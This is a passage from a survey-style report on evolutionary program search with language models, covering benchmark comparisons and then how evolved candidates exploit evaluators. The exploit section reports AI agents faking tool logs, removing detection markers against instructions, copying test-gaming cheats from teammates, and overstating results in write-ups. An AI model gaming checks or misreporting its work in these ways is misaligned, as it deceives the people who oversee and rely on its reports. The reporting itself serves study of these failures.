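On a second task, with larger matrices, the long run again beat sampling, by a factor of 1.15. It beat the pair of shorter runs, of 100 programs each, by a factor of 1.23, so the pair did worse than sampling without evolution. There is no obvious reason why two runs should do worse than both one long run and 200 separate samples, so chance differences between searches may be as large as the effect of inheritance. The prompt had a much larger effect. With a basic starting program and less background information, 200 samples produced no improvement on either task.

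Pirazzini and Lange also found a limit to numerical tuning. They used expert knowledge to define a large family of least-squares algorithms, then ran an optimizer over 200 configurations. Evolution did better because it could change parts of the program that nobody had listed as settings. Tuning the evolved program afterward made it another 1.11 times as fast, which supports the same division of work between evolution and tuning as Pelleriti and colleagues' results.

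Two other comparisons favor inheritance more clearly, at least with equal numbers of candidates:

- *Continually self-improving AI* compares the methods on ideas for training nanoGPT, a small language model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5 did about equally well in the first round of 80 ideas, but that evolution was ahead in the second and third rounds of the best of 160 and 240 independent ideas.
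- *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) covers programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Over ten searches with 64 proposals each, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws.

The nanoGPT result is the more persuasive of the two because each idea needs a training run, so the number of ideas is a reasonable measure of the compute used. *EvoFlux* (2026), which evolves sequences of tool calls for small language models, offers weaker evidence. Its best result came from the evolutionary phase in 88% to 98% of cases, but later attempts will sometimes beat earlier ones even if they inherit nothing from them.

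### One parent or a population

The simplest way to add inheritance is to keep only the best program so far and edit it repeatedly. Beck, Ogren and Kobren tested this at Oracle in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026). In each round, a language model wrote 64 or 512 edited versions of the current best program, and the best of these replaced the current program if it scored at least as well. This is the bit-flipping search from the 20-bit example, with a language model's edits in place of random flips. The comparison method drew the same number of samples but always edited the original program.

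Hill sampling did much better on circle packing. It also did better on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of its complement. It did about equally well on the problem of sums and differences of sets. Using a 20-billion-parameter model and less than five hours on eight GPUs, it found a circle packing slightly better than AlphaEvolve's.

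Beck and colleagues then added standard evolutionary methods to the search on the overlap problem. They tried editing several of the best programs, adding random or deliberately different ones, showing the model several programs at once, and keeping 64 separate subpopulations. Each change lowered the average result. However, they tested only one problem and one model. The problem also needed relatively few rounds of improvement, so the search may have met few dead ends that keeping a population could have helped it escape.

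ShinkaEvolve had found the opposite on circle packing, where always choosing the best parent eventually stalled the search. The budgets may explain the disagreement. ShinkaEvolve reached its result after about 150 programs, while hill sampling took 14 rounds of 512, or about 7,200. With hundreds of tries per round, a search has a good chance of improving on its one parent. When each test takes a lot of time or compute, choosing parents carefully could help more.

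*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison at equal token budgets. It ran each search with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 ALE-Bench problems, using 600,000 tokens (about four dollars) per problem. The scores are on the scale the contest organizer uses to rate human competitors.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 96 | 1,426 |
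| ShinkaEvolve, as adapted by the researchers | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short chains, each starting from nothing | 54 | 1,560 |
| Short chains, mostly starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

In a short chain, the model writes a program, sees its test results and revises it, for up to six turns. Each new prompt includes the best program so far, so selection accumulates over a few generations. These chains scored 133 points higher than independent sampling. ShinkaEvolve's archive did not produce a similar gain, partly because its long prompts left enough tokens for only 27 programs. Even with twice the budget, it scored 108 points below the short chains that built on the best program. In a separate set of runs, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both kinds of short chain.

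Carrying the best program from one chain to the next made no measurable difference. It can also do harm. On one contest problem, this method scored zero in 9 of 18 runs because every later attempt started from a program that had passed none of the public tests. A fresh start would have allowed another chance to find a working approach.

The advantage of revision over independent sampling is less certain outside ALE-Bench. On ten contests held after the model's training data ended, short revision chains started from scratch scored 73.2% of the best result found and independent samples scored 75.2%, a difference too small to show which is better. Revision also gives the model error messages that sampling does not, so some of the gain may come from debugging. When Xu and colleagues reduced the feedback to the total score and the number of tests passed, the share of next attempts that fully repaired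 a partly failing program fell from 52% to 36%. Final scores also fell, but by an amount within the noise.

Elaborate populations might still help in much longer searches. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work in which a very simple evolutionary method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. But none of the controlled comparisons tested simple methods on a search as large as FunSearch's search for cap sets, where success was so rare that an average over a few runs would probably have missed it.

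## Whether stronger AI designers rely less on evolutionary search

Most of the comparisons with repeated sampling held the language model fixed. A better model might change the result, since an operator that always makes the right change, as in the 20-bit example, needs no selection. As models improve, developers could abandon evolutionary search and let the model try and discard alternatives in its own reasoning before submitting anything. Or they could keep the outer search and supply it with fewer, better variants. So far, the evidence favors reasoning inside the model for many mathematical proofs, and a smaller outer search for problems where the score can always go a little higher. There are few signs that search is disappearing altogether.

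### Fewer programs for the same packing

FunSearch took about a million samples to find its record cap set in 2023. In 2025, AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples, and ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after about 150. These counts are not directly comparable because the tasks were different, and one AlphaEvolve sample can be a whole program that runs its own search for hours, while a FunSearch sample is only a short function. Better models also explain only part of the drop, because ShinkaEvolve's designers changed the loop specifically to save samples.

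Circle packing allows a fairer comparison because several groups have tried it with models of different sizes. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) ran two small models in the same evolutionary loop, three times each. The table also includes the earlier hill-sampling and ShinkaEvolve results.

| Search | Language model | Programs per run | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThetaEvolve, model not trained further | 1.5 billion parameters | 307,200 | 2.249 |
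| ThetaEvolve, model not trained further | 8 billion parameters | 33,280 | 2.63598 |
| Hill sampling | 20 billion parameters | about 7,200 | above 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | several leading models of 2025 | about 150 | 2.63598 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model did far better than the smaller model with about a ninth as many programs. It uses roughly five times as much computation per token, but if the answers were equally long, the smaller model used more computation in total. The smaller model's best score rose by only 0.11 over its last 200,000 programs, so extra selection was not making up for its weak proposals. The last two rows differ from the others in prompts and selection rules as well as models, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

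Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one and found that a search that tries fewer programs does not always cost less.

### One prompt per problem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after posting them.

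This is the best evidence that a strong enough model can do without an outer evolutionary loop. For most of these problems, the project did not keep a population of partial proofs and breed from the best. It succeeded on only about 9% of the problems, which is a kind of selection, but it carried nothing over from a failure on one problem to the next.

Proofs suit a single long attempt better than packing problems do, because a model can check each step of a proof and tell when it has finished. A half-finished proof also has no obvious score for an evaluator to use. Some of the search probably still happens within the model's reasoning, where it may try and drop many approaches before it answers, and the number of prompts does not measure that work.

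Other methods could make progress on the roughly 3,600 problems where none has been reported. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, used agents that built on one another's findings.

### Selection among teams of agents

Google DeepMind's work on quantum programs, published in November 2026, looks more like the work of a research institute than evolutionary search. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of Gemini 4 agents designed programs for quantum computers that do not exist yet. The agents tried to reduce the resources each program needed. For most of the problems, this was measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a resource-intensive operation on error-corrected machines. Nobody can test most of these programs by running them, so the agents had to prove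 in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that each program was correct and needed only the resources they claimed.

The teams shared a wiki and met in an online conference every four hours to criticize one another's ideas. The wiki still provided selection and inheritance, because it held the best verified program for each problem and any new team could start from that program. A replacement had to pass an independent check and normally had to cut the cost by at least 5%.

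One task was to compute the arcsine function. The agents first used only operations that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and reached a cost of 498,168. Starting from that program and using Lean, they lowered the cost to 415,200, and then to 369,800 with operations that the quick test could not handle. The best published method has a cost of more than 108 million and is less accurate.

In another task, simulating how a molecule reacts to light, the record passed between teams eight times after the first team's initial run. The final program combined techniques from three teams and used about an eighth of the baseline's resources. Combining techniques this way resembles crossover, except that the agents had reasons to expect the parts to work together and proved that they did.

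The wiki also recorded why ideas had failed. One note proved that a proposed shortcut could not work, which ended two other proposals as well. An ordinary evolutionary search drops a bad variant without recording why it failed, so a later variant may repeat the mistake. Pelleriti and colleagues saw this when language models kept restoring lines they had deleted.

On three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues attributed an average of 61% of the savings to ideas within a team, 24% to conferences and 15% to other teams' wiki entries. These shares are hard to separate, and they don't show how isolated teams would have done. They also understate inheritance, because a team's own ideas usually built on its earlier programs. So this work kept evolutionary selection but not the random choice of parents or the large archive, and the agents made fewer changes and thought more about each one.

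### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model never changes, so whatever a search learns has to fit into the next prompt. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead kept training a model on the one problem it was trying to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and repeats these steps 50 times, at a cost of about $500 per problem:

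1. Choose eight earlier solutions from an archive, favoring those that scored well or led to good ones, and those the search has rarely used.
2. Have the model write 64 new solutions from each.
3. Score all 512 and add them to the archive.
4. Train the model to make solutions like the best ones more likely.

TTT-Discover uses a different training rule from ordinary reinforcement learning because the search needs one excellent solution, not a good average. Suppose four solutions earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1.1. Training for a higher average would strengthen the last three by similar amounts. TTT-Discover instead computes e^(βR) for each reward R, divides it by the group's average and subtracts 1. If β is 10, the results are −1, −0.15, −0.15 and +1.30, so training strengthens only the best solution. The system adjusts β during the run.

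Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of their method to test it on one task, which was to write a fast GPU kernel for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Builds on earlier solutions, no training | 2,061 |
| Trains, but always starts from nothing | 5,274 |
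| 25,600 independent samples | 5,352 |

Training alone barely helped. Building on earlier solutions produced a kernel 2.6 times as fast as independent sampling did, and adding training made it another 1.7 times as fast. The comparison covers only one task, but the gaps are large. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with ThetaEvolve, which also trains its model during the search. When training always started from the initial program, it did worse than evolution without training. They suggest that the model has almost no chance of writing an advanced program in one step, so it has to learn from a series of smaller improvements.

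*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) cites both systems as examples of replacing the evolutionary loop with reinforcement learning. Both still have an evolutionary loop by this report's narrower definition, because in each round they choose scored solutions, alter them and score the results.

However, training can move some of what the search finds into the model. After 150 rounds of training on circle packing, Wang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model improved programs faster than it had before training, even on problems it had not trained on. A later search could therefore start with a better source of variants. But in long searches, this small model also did better with a population of 10,000 programs than with one of 70, although the smaller population gave faster progress at first.

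One of TTT-Discover's baselines suggests that stronger models could replace evolutionary search. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where lower is better, 25,600 independent samples from a newer model reached 0.380906, compared with 0.380924 for AlphaEvolve, which used older Gemini models but built on earlier solutions. The full TTT-Discover method did better than both, at 0.380876. On two other mathematical problems, however, independent sampling did worse than AlphaEvolve.

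### An agent that keeps or discards changes

Numerical settings are a hard test of a model's ability to predict what will work, because even an expert often cannot say which learning rate will be best. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* program gives one agent the training code for a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the prediction error falls. Otherwise, it returns to the best version so far. This is hill climbing with guided variation, although the agent also sees a list of earlier experiments, including the failures.

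*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used this setup to compare nine methods. Each had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and three separate runs. Most could change only 14 settings, but one agent could rewrite any of the training code. The classical methods included CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that learns which variables to change together, and TPE, which builds a statistical model of the settings that have worked. The table shows the average of each method's best errors, in bits per byte of text. The starting code had an error of about 0.991.

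| Method | Error | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with a 0.8-billion-parameter model | 0.9766 | 13% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, 27-billion-parameter model | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, 27-billion-parameter model | 0.9904 | 1% |

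Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classical methods still beat language models working alone. But with the strongest model, Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent was only 0.0002 behind TPE, much less than the variation between runs. The agent's results improved greatly with model size. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, it made no real gain. Anthropic has since released several models stronger than Opus 4.6, so an agent may now be ahead. However, the 24 hours did not include the time the language models took to respond, which favored the agents.

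The agent limited to 14 settings did worse than random search because it settled on a narrow range early and made only tiny changes. It rarely ran out of memory but learned little.

Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In 30% of trials, a language model receives the proposal, the recent results and the internal state of CMA-ES. It can replace the proposal with its own choice, and nearly always does. In one case, it changed the batch size from 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a type of attention that saves memory. CMA-ES learns from every trial, including those where the model chose the settings.

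Letting the 27-billion-parameter language model decide 80% of trials raised the error to 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone. In one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model's choices made up 32% of trials but only 25% of improvements. Its individual suggestions were thus no better than those of CMA-ES, and may have helped because they were different. These results come from one small tuning problem, where an algorithm that needs little compute and tracks results carefully was still useful even with a strong model available.

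### Random search inside the programs

A capable designer can also write the search into the program, where it runs without the designer's further help. ImprovEvolve has a language model write three functions: one that makes a starting solution, one that improves a solution and one that disturbs it at random. Ordinary code alternates between disturbing and improving, and never accepts a worse result. An outer evolutionary search improves the three functions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first five programs, and Gemini 3 Flash made the later changes because using the stronger model throughout would have cost too much.

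One test was to fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon. The best human packing had an outer side length of 3.9434, AlphaEvolve reached 3.9301, and ImprovEvolve reached 3.9245. But general-purpose optimization software had already reached 3.9249 after people wrote the problem in a suitable mathematical form, so there was almost no need to evolve programs for this problem.

TTT-Discover's best programs also use random search. Its solution to the overlap problem combines gradient descent with random hill climbing and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. Its programs for two past programming contests, which would have placed first, also use simulated annealing. The model wrote these programs after extensive training on each problem, yet they still rely heavily on random trials, which take almost no compute. So even when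 a method uses fewer language-model samples, each program can still test a very large number of blind variants.

### Expensive experiments and new investment

Investors still expect demand for this kind of search. Hiverge, a startup in Cambridge whose founders include two of FunSearch's creators, announced $40 million in new funding on December 3, 2026. *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026) reports that its platform evolves competing algorithms over successive generations and that customers define what counts as success. Airbus has used it to plan which images its satellites take. The funding doesn't show that Hiverge's method does better than a strong coding agent working alone.

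Companies can often measure speed or cost, but much of AI research has no simple score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

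Even with a clear measure of success, models can struggle to find a new idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

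These models could not work out the right method in advance, so they still needed to test their ideas, and testing did not make up for the ideas they lacked. Neither study compared them with an evolutionary search, so it is unknown whether one would have done better. When experiments are expensive, a search can try only a few variants, so its results depend heavily on how good those variants are. Stronger models would probably help most on such problems, but they would still have to run the experiments.

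## How evolved candidates exploit the evaluator

Experiments improve a design only if the score measures what the designer wants. Selection favors whatever raises the score, so a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can win without doing the task. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a flaw.

### How a rare exploit takes over

If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a developer who tries 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of encountering an exploit. A search over 50,000 independent candidates produces about five exploits on average and has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one.

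Selection spreads exploits through the population. For example, one candidate in a population of 1,000 might have a perfect score because of an exploit. If each parent is the better of two candidates drawn at random, and children inherit the exploit, its share roughly doubles each generation while it is rare. Ignoring random fluctuations, it makes up 64% of the population after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Candidates without the exploit disappear, including any that were close to what the designer wanted.

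Repeated sampling would produce the same five exploits and might return one of them, but it would not build on them. Cumulative selection can also assemble an exploit that no single sample would contain, if each step toward it raises the score. The rate of one in 10,000 is illustrative. A language model might produce fewer exploits than random mutation does if it understands the designer's aim, or more if it is good at spotting flaws.

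### Deleted answers and organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, designs and simulated creatures. Lehman, Clune and colleagues think the most common surprise is that researchers selected for something other than what they intended.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving its code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers reportedly gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others that were still broken.

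Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to block any mutation that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

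Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

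Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection does not show how often searches go wrong like this.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents, which rewrite their own code, sometimes faked tool use. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a log of unit tests it had never run. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. Zhang and colleagues found that the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to fake tool use when its record of earlier tool calls had become very long. The faking was therefore a weakness of the model and not necessarily a result of selection.

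They then ran the system for 150 rounds, scoring agents on how well they solved this problem. Whenever a tool actually ran, the agent's code added special markers to the record. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted a faked tool run. An agent earned one point if it had no fakes, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model.

One agent averaged 1.67 points with honest changes, such as deleting fake tool results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the evaluator relied on for detection, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. Selecting only the highest score would have favored this agent over the honest one. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format. Selection would have rewarded the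 edit whether or not the model meant to cheat.

The agents still cheated even though they could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but give no rates.

### A score better than the true optimum

A particularly clear case in the AlphaEvolve study of 67 problems concerns how few triangles a large network can contain, given the share of possible links that are present. Each program supplied 100 networks, and each network gave one point on a graph, with its share of links on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. The evaluator joined neighboring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under those lines.

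Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake when the area fell below the true minimum, which mathematicians already knew. A straight line between the values for two possible networks can pass through values that no network can have. With half of all links present, a network can have no triangles at all, and with two-thirds present, at least 22.2% of all triples must form triangles. Halfway between, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. The search had placed its points where such gaps reduced the area.

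The researchers replaced the straight lines with limits that follow from a proven rule about how fast the minimum can rise. The search then approached the correct curve. On an unsolved problem, they would have had no known answer to check the results against.

Other exploits came from approximations. If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only some points, the function can dip below zero between them. Checks that relied on answers from cheap language models could also be exploited. For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues guarded against exploits from the start. When searching for cylinders that all touch one another, for example, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube, because the search could otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit small numerical errors.

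### Exact checks and their limits

Exact calculation removes this kind of numerical error. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower an upper bound on how fast the work of matrix multiplication must grow with matrix size. Each evolved program ran for about five hours on one GPU, using slightly inexact numbers. The researchers then converted the final solution to fractions, recomputed the result exactly, and rounded every logarithm so that rounding could not make the bound look better than it was. A search can therefore use a fast, imperfect evaluator as long as a strict one checks the final result, though it may use all its compute on candidates that fail that check.

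Exact arithmetic would not have fixed the triangle problem, because the evaluator computed the wrong quantity. It can also narrow a search. For a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates so that they could check every contact exactly, which excluded some valid arrangements. Formal proof has a similar limit, because a proof checker verifies only the statement it is given, which may not be what the designer meant. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that methods of this kind cover only the parts of science that have evaluators.

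Tests that the search never uses can reveal other gaps. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a program that worked on grids of every size, but the evaluator scored only grids whose side was a perfect square. The evolved program was optimal on all of those, but it performed inconsistently when the researchers tried other sizes. Held-out tests also exposed overfitting in evolutionary coding runs. However, held-out tests stop being independent once their results influence which candidates survive, as in Ofria's experiment.

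A second evaluator helps if it has different flaws. If one in 100 of the exploits that pass the first evaluator also passes the second, the expected number of successful exploits among 50,000 candidates falls from five to 0.05, but it stays at five if both evaluators share the flaw. Google, for example, used more than a simulator to test its scheduling rule, and the circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified had to pass separate verification, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

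People still do much of the work of designing scores and checking results. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a fully computational check of correctness or certification by an expert. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another mathematical project with AlphaEvolve, the most time-consuming part was revising the score and related choices until they matched the intended goal. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also relies on mathematicians to design scores that reflect the real problem and to prove that a pattern in the tests holds generally. Reviewing thousands of candidates by hand would take too long, so people usually review only the winners. Some evolved programs are also hard to understand.

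A log of each candidate's ancestry makes review easier. Sakana AI says it found the removed markers by using such a log to trace the perfect score to the change that produced it. But someone has to be suspicious enough to read the log, and by then the search may have already generated new candidates from the one that cheated.

### Do evolution strategies cheat less?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone than reinforcement learning to exploit a flawed reward. Their evidence is the brevity test, in which the reward depended only on how closely an answer's length matched that of the shortest correct answer. If the correct answer was "Red," any three characters would earn the full reward. They ran the test on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, produced meaningless symbols.

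Cheating occurred with GRPO only when the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or very small, and it did not occur with evolution strategies even without a penalty. But each setting had only four runs, so the main comparison includes just eight runs of evolution strategies, four in each of two settings. If cheating occurred in 30% of such runs, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in eight.

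Qiu and colleagues attribute this to averaging over slightly altered copies of the model, and add that GRPO's random choice of each word gives it more chances to find a cheat. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers say they still lack direct evidence. Averaging would not protect against a flaw that most nearby versions of the model can exploit. The claim needs tests on more tasks and models, especially since GRPO did much better on Countdown in another group's experiments than in those of Qiu and colleagues.

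### Cheating by imitation

Cheating can also spread among AI agents without an evolutionary search. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

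Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

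The agents read a teammate's solution and used the same trick in their own code, although their weights stayed fixed and no designer was choosing programs to breed from. In a designer's search, a rejected candidate normally leaves no descendants, but here rejected cheats spread too. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where the record had no labels. After one planted agent cheated, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor did the same, compared with 2% of the others.

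Acceptance still affected copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the rate from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if the record had not labeled the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends hidden tests before any work is accepted, early warnings, and a way for honest agents to reverse an acceptance.

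These results may not apply to other kinds of work, since every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But systems like AlphaEvolve also put earlier programs and their scores in the language model's prompt. If selection put a successful cheat there, the model could imitate it and spread it faster than copying alone would.

### Control of the evaluator

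In GenProg, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, designers controlled the evolution but still bred candidates they did not want, because selection acts only on the score and a candidate can have any property the score does not measure. They discovered the problem through something other than the score, such as a known mathematical answer, an inspection of the programs or a record of code changes, and then corrected it. Ofria had less control because his organisms competed to copy themselves and he could only filter the results. With shared records like Vaid's, a designer who rejects a cheat may still have to stop other agents from copying it.

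## What continued use implies about highly capable designers

Exploits make evolutionary search harder to use, but developers have not given it up. Google DeepMind has some of the world's strongest language models and still uses AlphaEvolve to design its chips. If designers this good still breed from the best of many variants, perhaps every designer would. Gary Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, and Bostrom each support parts of such an argument. The full version below is a reconstruction:

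1. Today's leading AI laboratories are capable designers.
2. They still use evolutionary search.
3. They use it for reasons that greater capability would not remove.
4. So far more capable designers would use it too.
5. So a civilization of such designers would pay a price if it gave up all evolution.

Few people would dispute that these laboratories are capable, and they do use evolutionary search, but they spend most of their computing power on other methods. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that the best known way to turn a compute budget into capability is to train one large model, not millions of varied small ones. Developers mostly use evolutionary search to improve what surrounds that large training run, such as kernels, schedulers and settings. The argument therefore depends on why they use it there and whether those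 reasons would last.

### Campbell's thesis

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the most general reason to think highly capable designers would still use evolutionary search. In 1960 he proposed that all discovery works by "blind variation and selective retention," meaning that people try things without knowing what will work and keep what does. He called this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge." Anyone who goes beyond what they already know has to guess, however intelligent they are. Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* later extended this kind of explanation well beyond biology and the growth of knowledge.

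Simonton (2022) stresses in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell did not base the theory on Darwin or require the variations to be random. The philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar idea in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton, the theory's most active defender among psychologists, admits that he added the Darwinian basis and the randomness requirement himself, and that they attracted much of the criticism.

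Critics reply that inventors do not guess blindly. Suppose three in ten of an engineer's ideas work, compared with one in a million random changes. Her ideas are guided in the biologist's sense, and blind only in Campbell's looser sense that she cannot tell in advance which ones will work. Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides mostly agree on the facts, and that few people would deny Campbell's claim in this looser sense.

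Simonton's own formulas support her point. He scores an idea from 0 to 1 on the chance that it comes to mind at once (p), its usefulness (u), and how well its creator already knew that usefulness (v). Creativity is then (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and "sightedness" is p × u × v. An original and useful idea that began as a hunch might have p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, which gives a creativity of 0.41 and a sightedness of only 0.045. If all three values are 0.9, sightedness rises to 0.73 and creativity drops to 0.009. An idea scores zero for creativity if its creator knew in advance exactly how useful it would be. Creative ideas are therefore unsighted by definition, but the formulas don't show how often a very capable designer would need one.

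How often the designer is wrong matters more. The engineer in the example needs about three tries on average and has no use for a population. Someone who succeeds once in a million tries has much more to gain from building on partial successes. Under Campbell's thesis, every fallible designer has a reason to test ideas, but not necessarily to breed new ones from the results.

### Effects that designers learn by trial

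Cziko thinks Campbell went too far, since some things come to fit their surroundings without any selection. A locksmith, for example, can press a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks. But Cziko defends the narrower claim that when nobody can predict the properties of a new combination from its parts, people can only discover them by making it. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is poisonous, yet together they make table salt.

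But whether a property is predictable depends on the available theory. The properties of salt no longer surprise chemists. Cziko's own example of backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in neural networks, is also out of date. He warned that a network trained this way could get stuck at a poor solution and have to start again from new random weights, which he counted as a return to blind variation and selection. Developers have since trained models with billions of weights by gradient descent, usually in one large run, and the need for selection, which had seemed basic, turned out to matter much less at this larger scale.

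Better theory may never completely remove the need for trials. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues against the idea that an evolution-like search will design the main algorithm of a future general AI, but still describes automatic search over settings such as the learning rate as plausible, because sometimes the best way to choose a setting is to try it. Predicting a training run exactly may take as much computing as the run itself. An approximate prediction takes less, but it can only distinguish options that differ by more than its error.

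Suppose a designer can predict scores to within one point. It can reject an option that is ten points worse without testing it, but it cannot rank ten options that lie within half a point of one another. A designer with a tenth of that error could rank most of them and would need tests only for smaller differences. Better designers would therefore gain less from each test. They might still run many tests, because a small improvement is valuable at a large enough scale. For example, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

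Some problems are also much easier to check than to solve. A computer can verify AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions by comparing 175,528 pairs of spheres, which takes a fraction of a second, but finding the arrangement took a long search. Most computer scientists expect that some problems of this kind have no efficient method of solution. If they are right, then for large cases even a superintelligence would have to search or accept an imperfect answer.

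But such a search doesn't have to be evolutionary. In Cziko's example of guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card, a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so no wrong guess is a better starting point than another. Evolutionary search helps when scores show partial progress but nobody understands the problem well enough to calculate the answer.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

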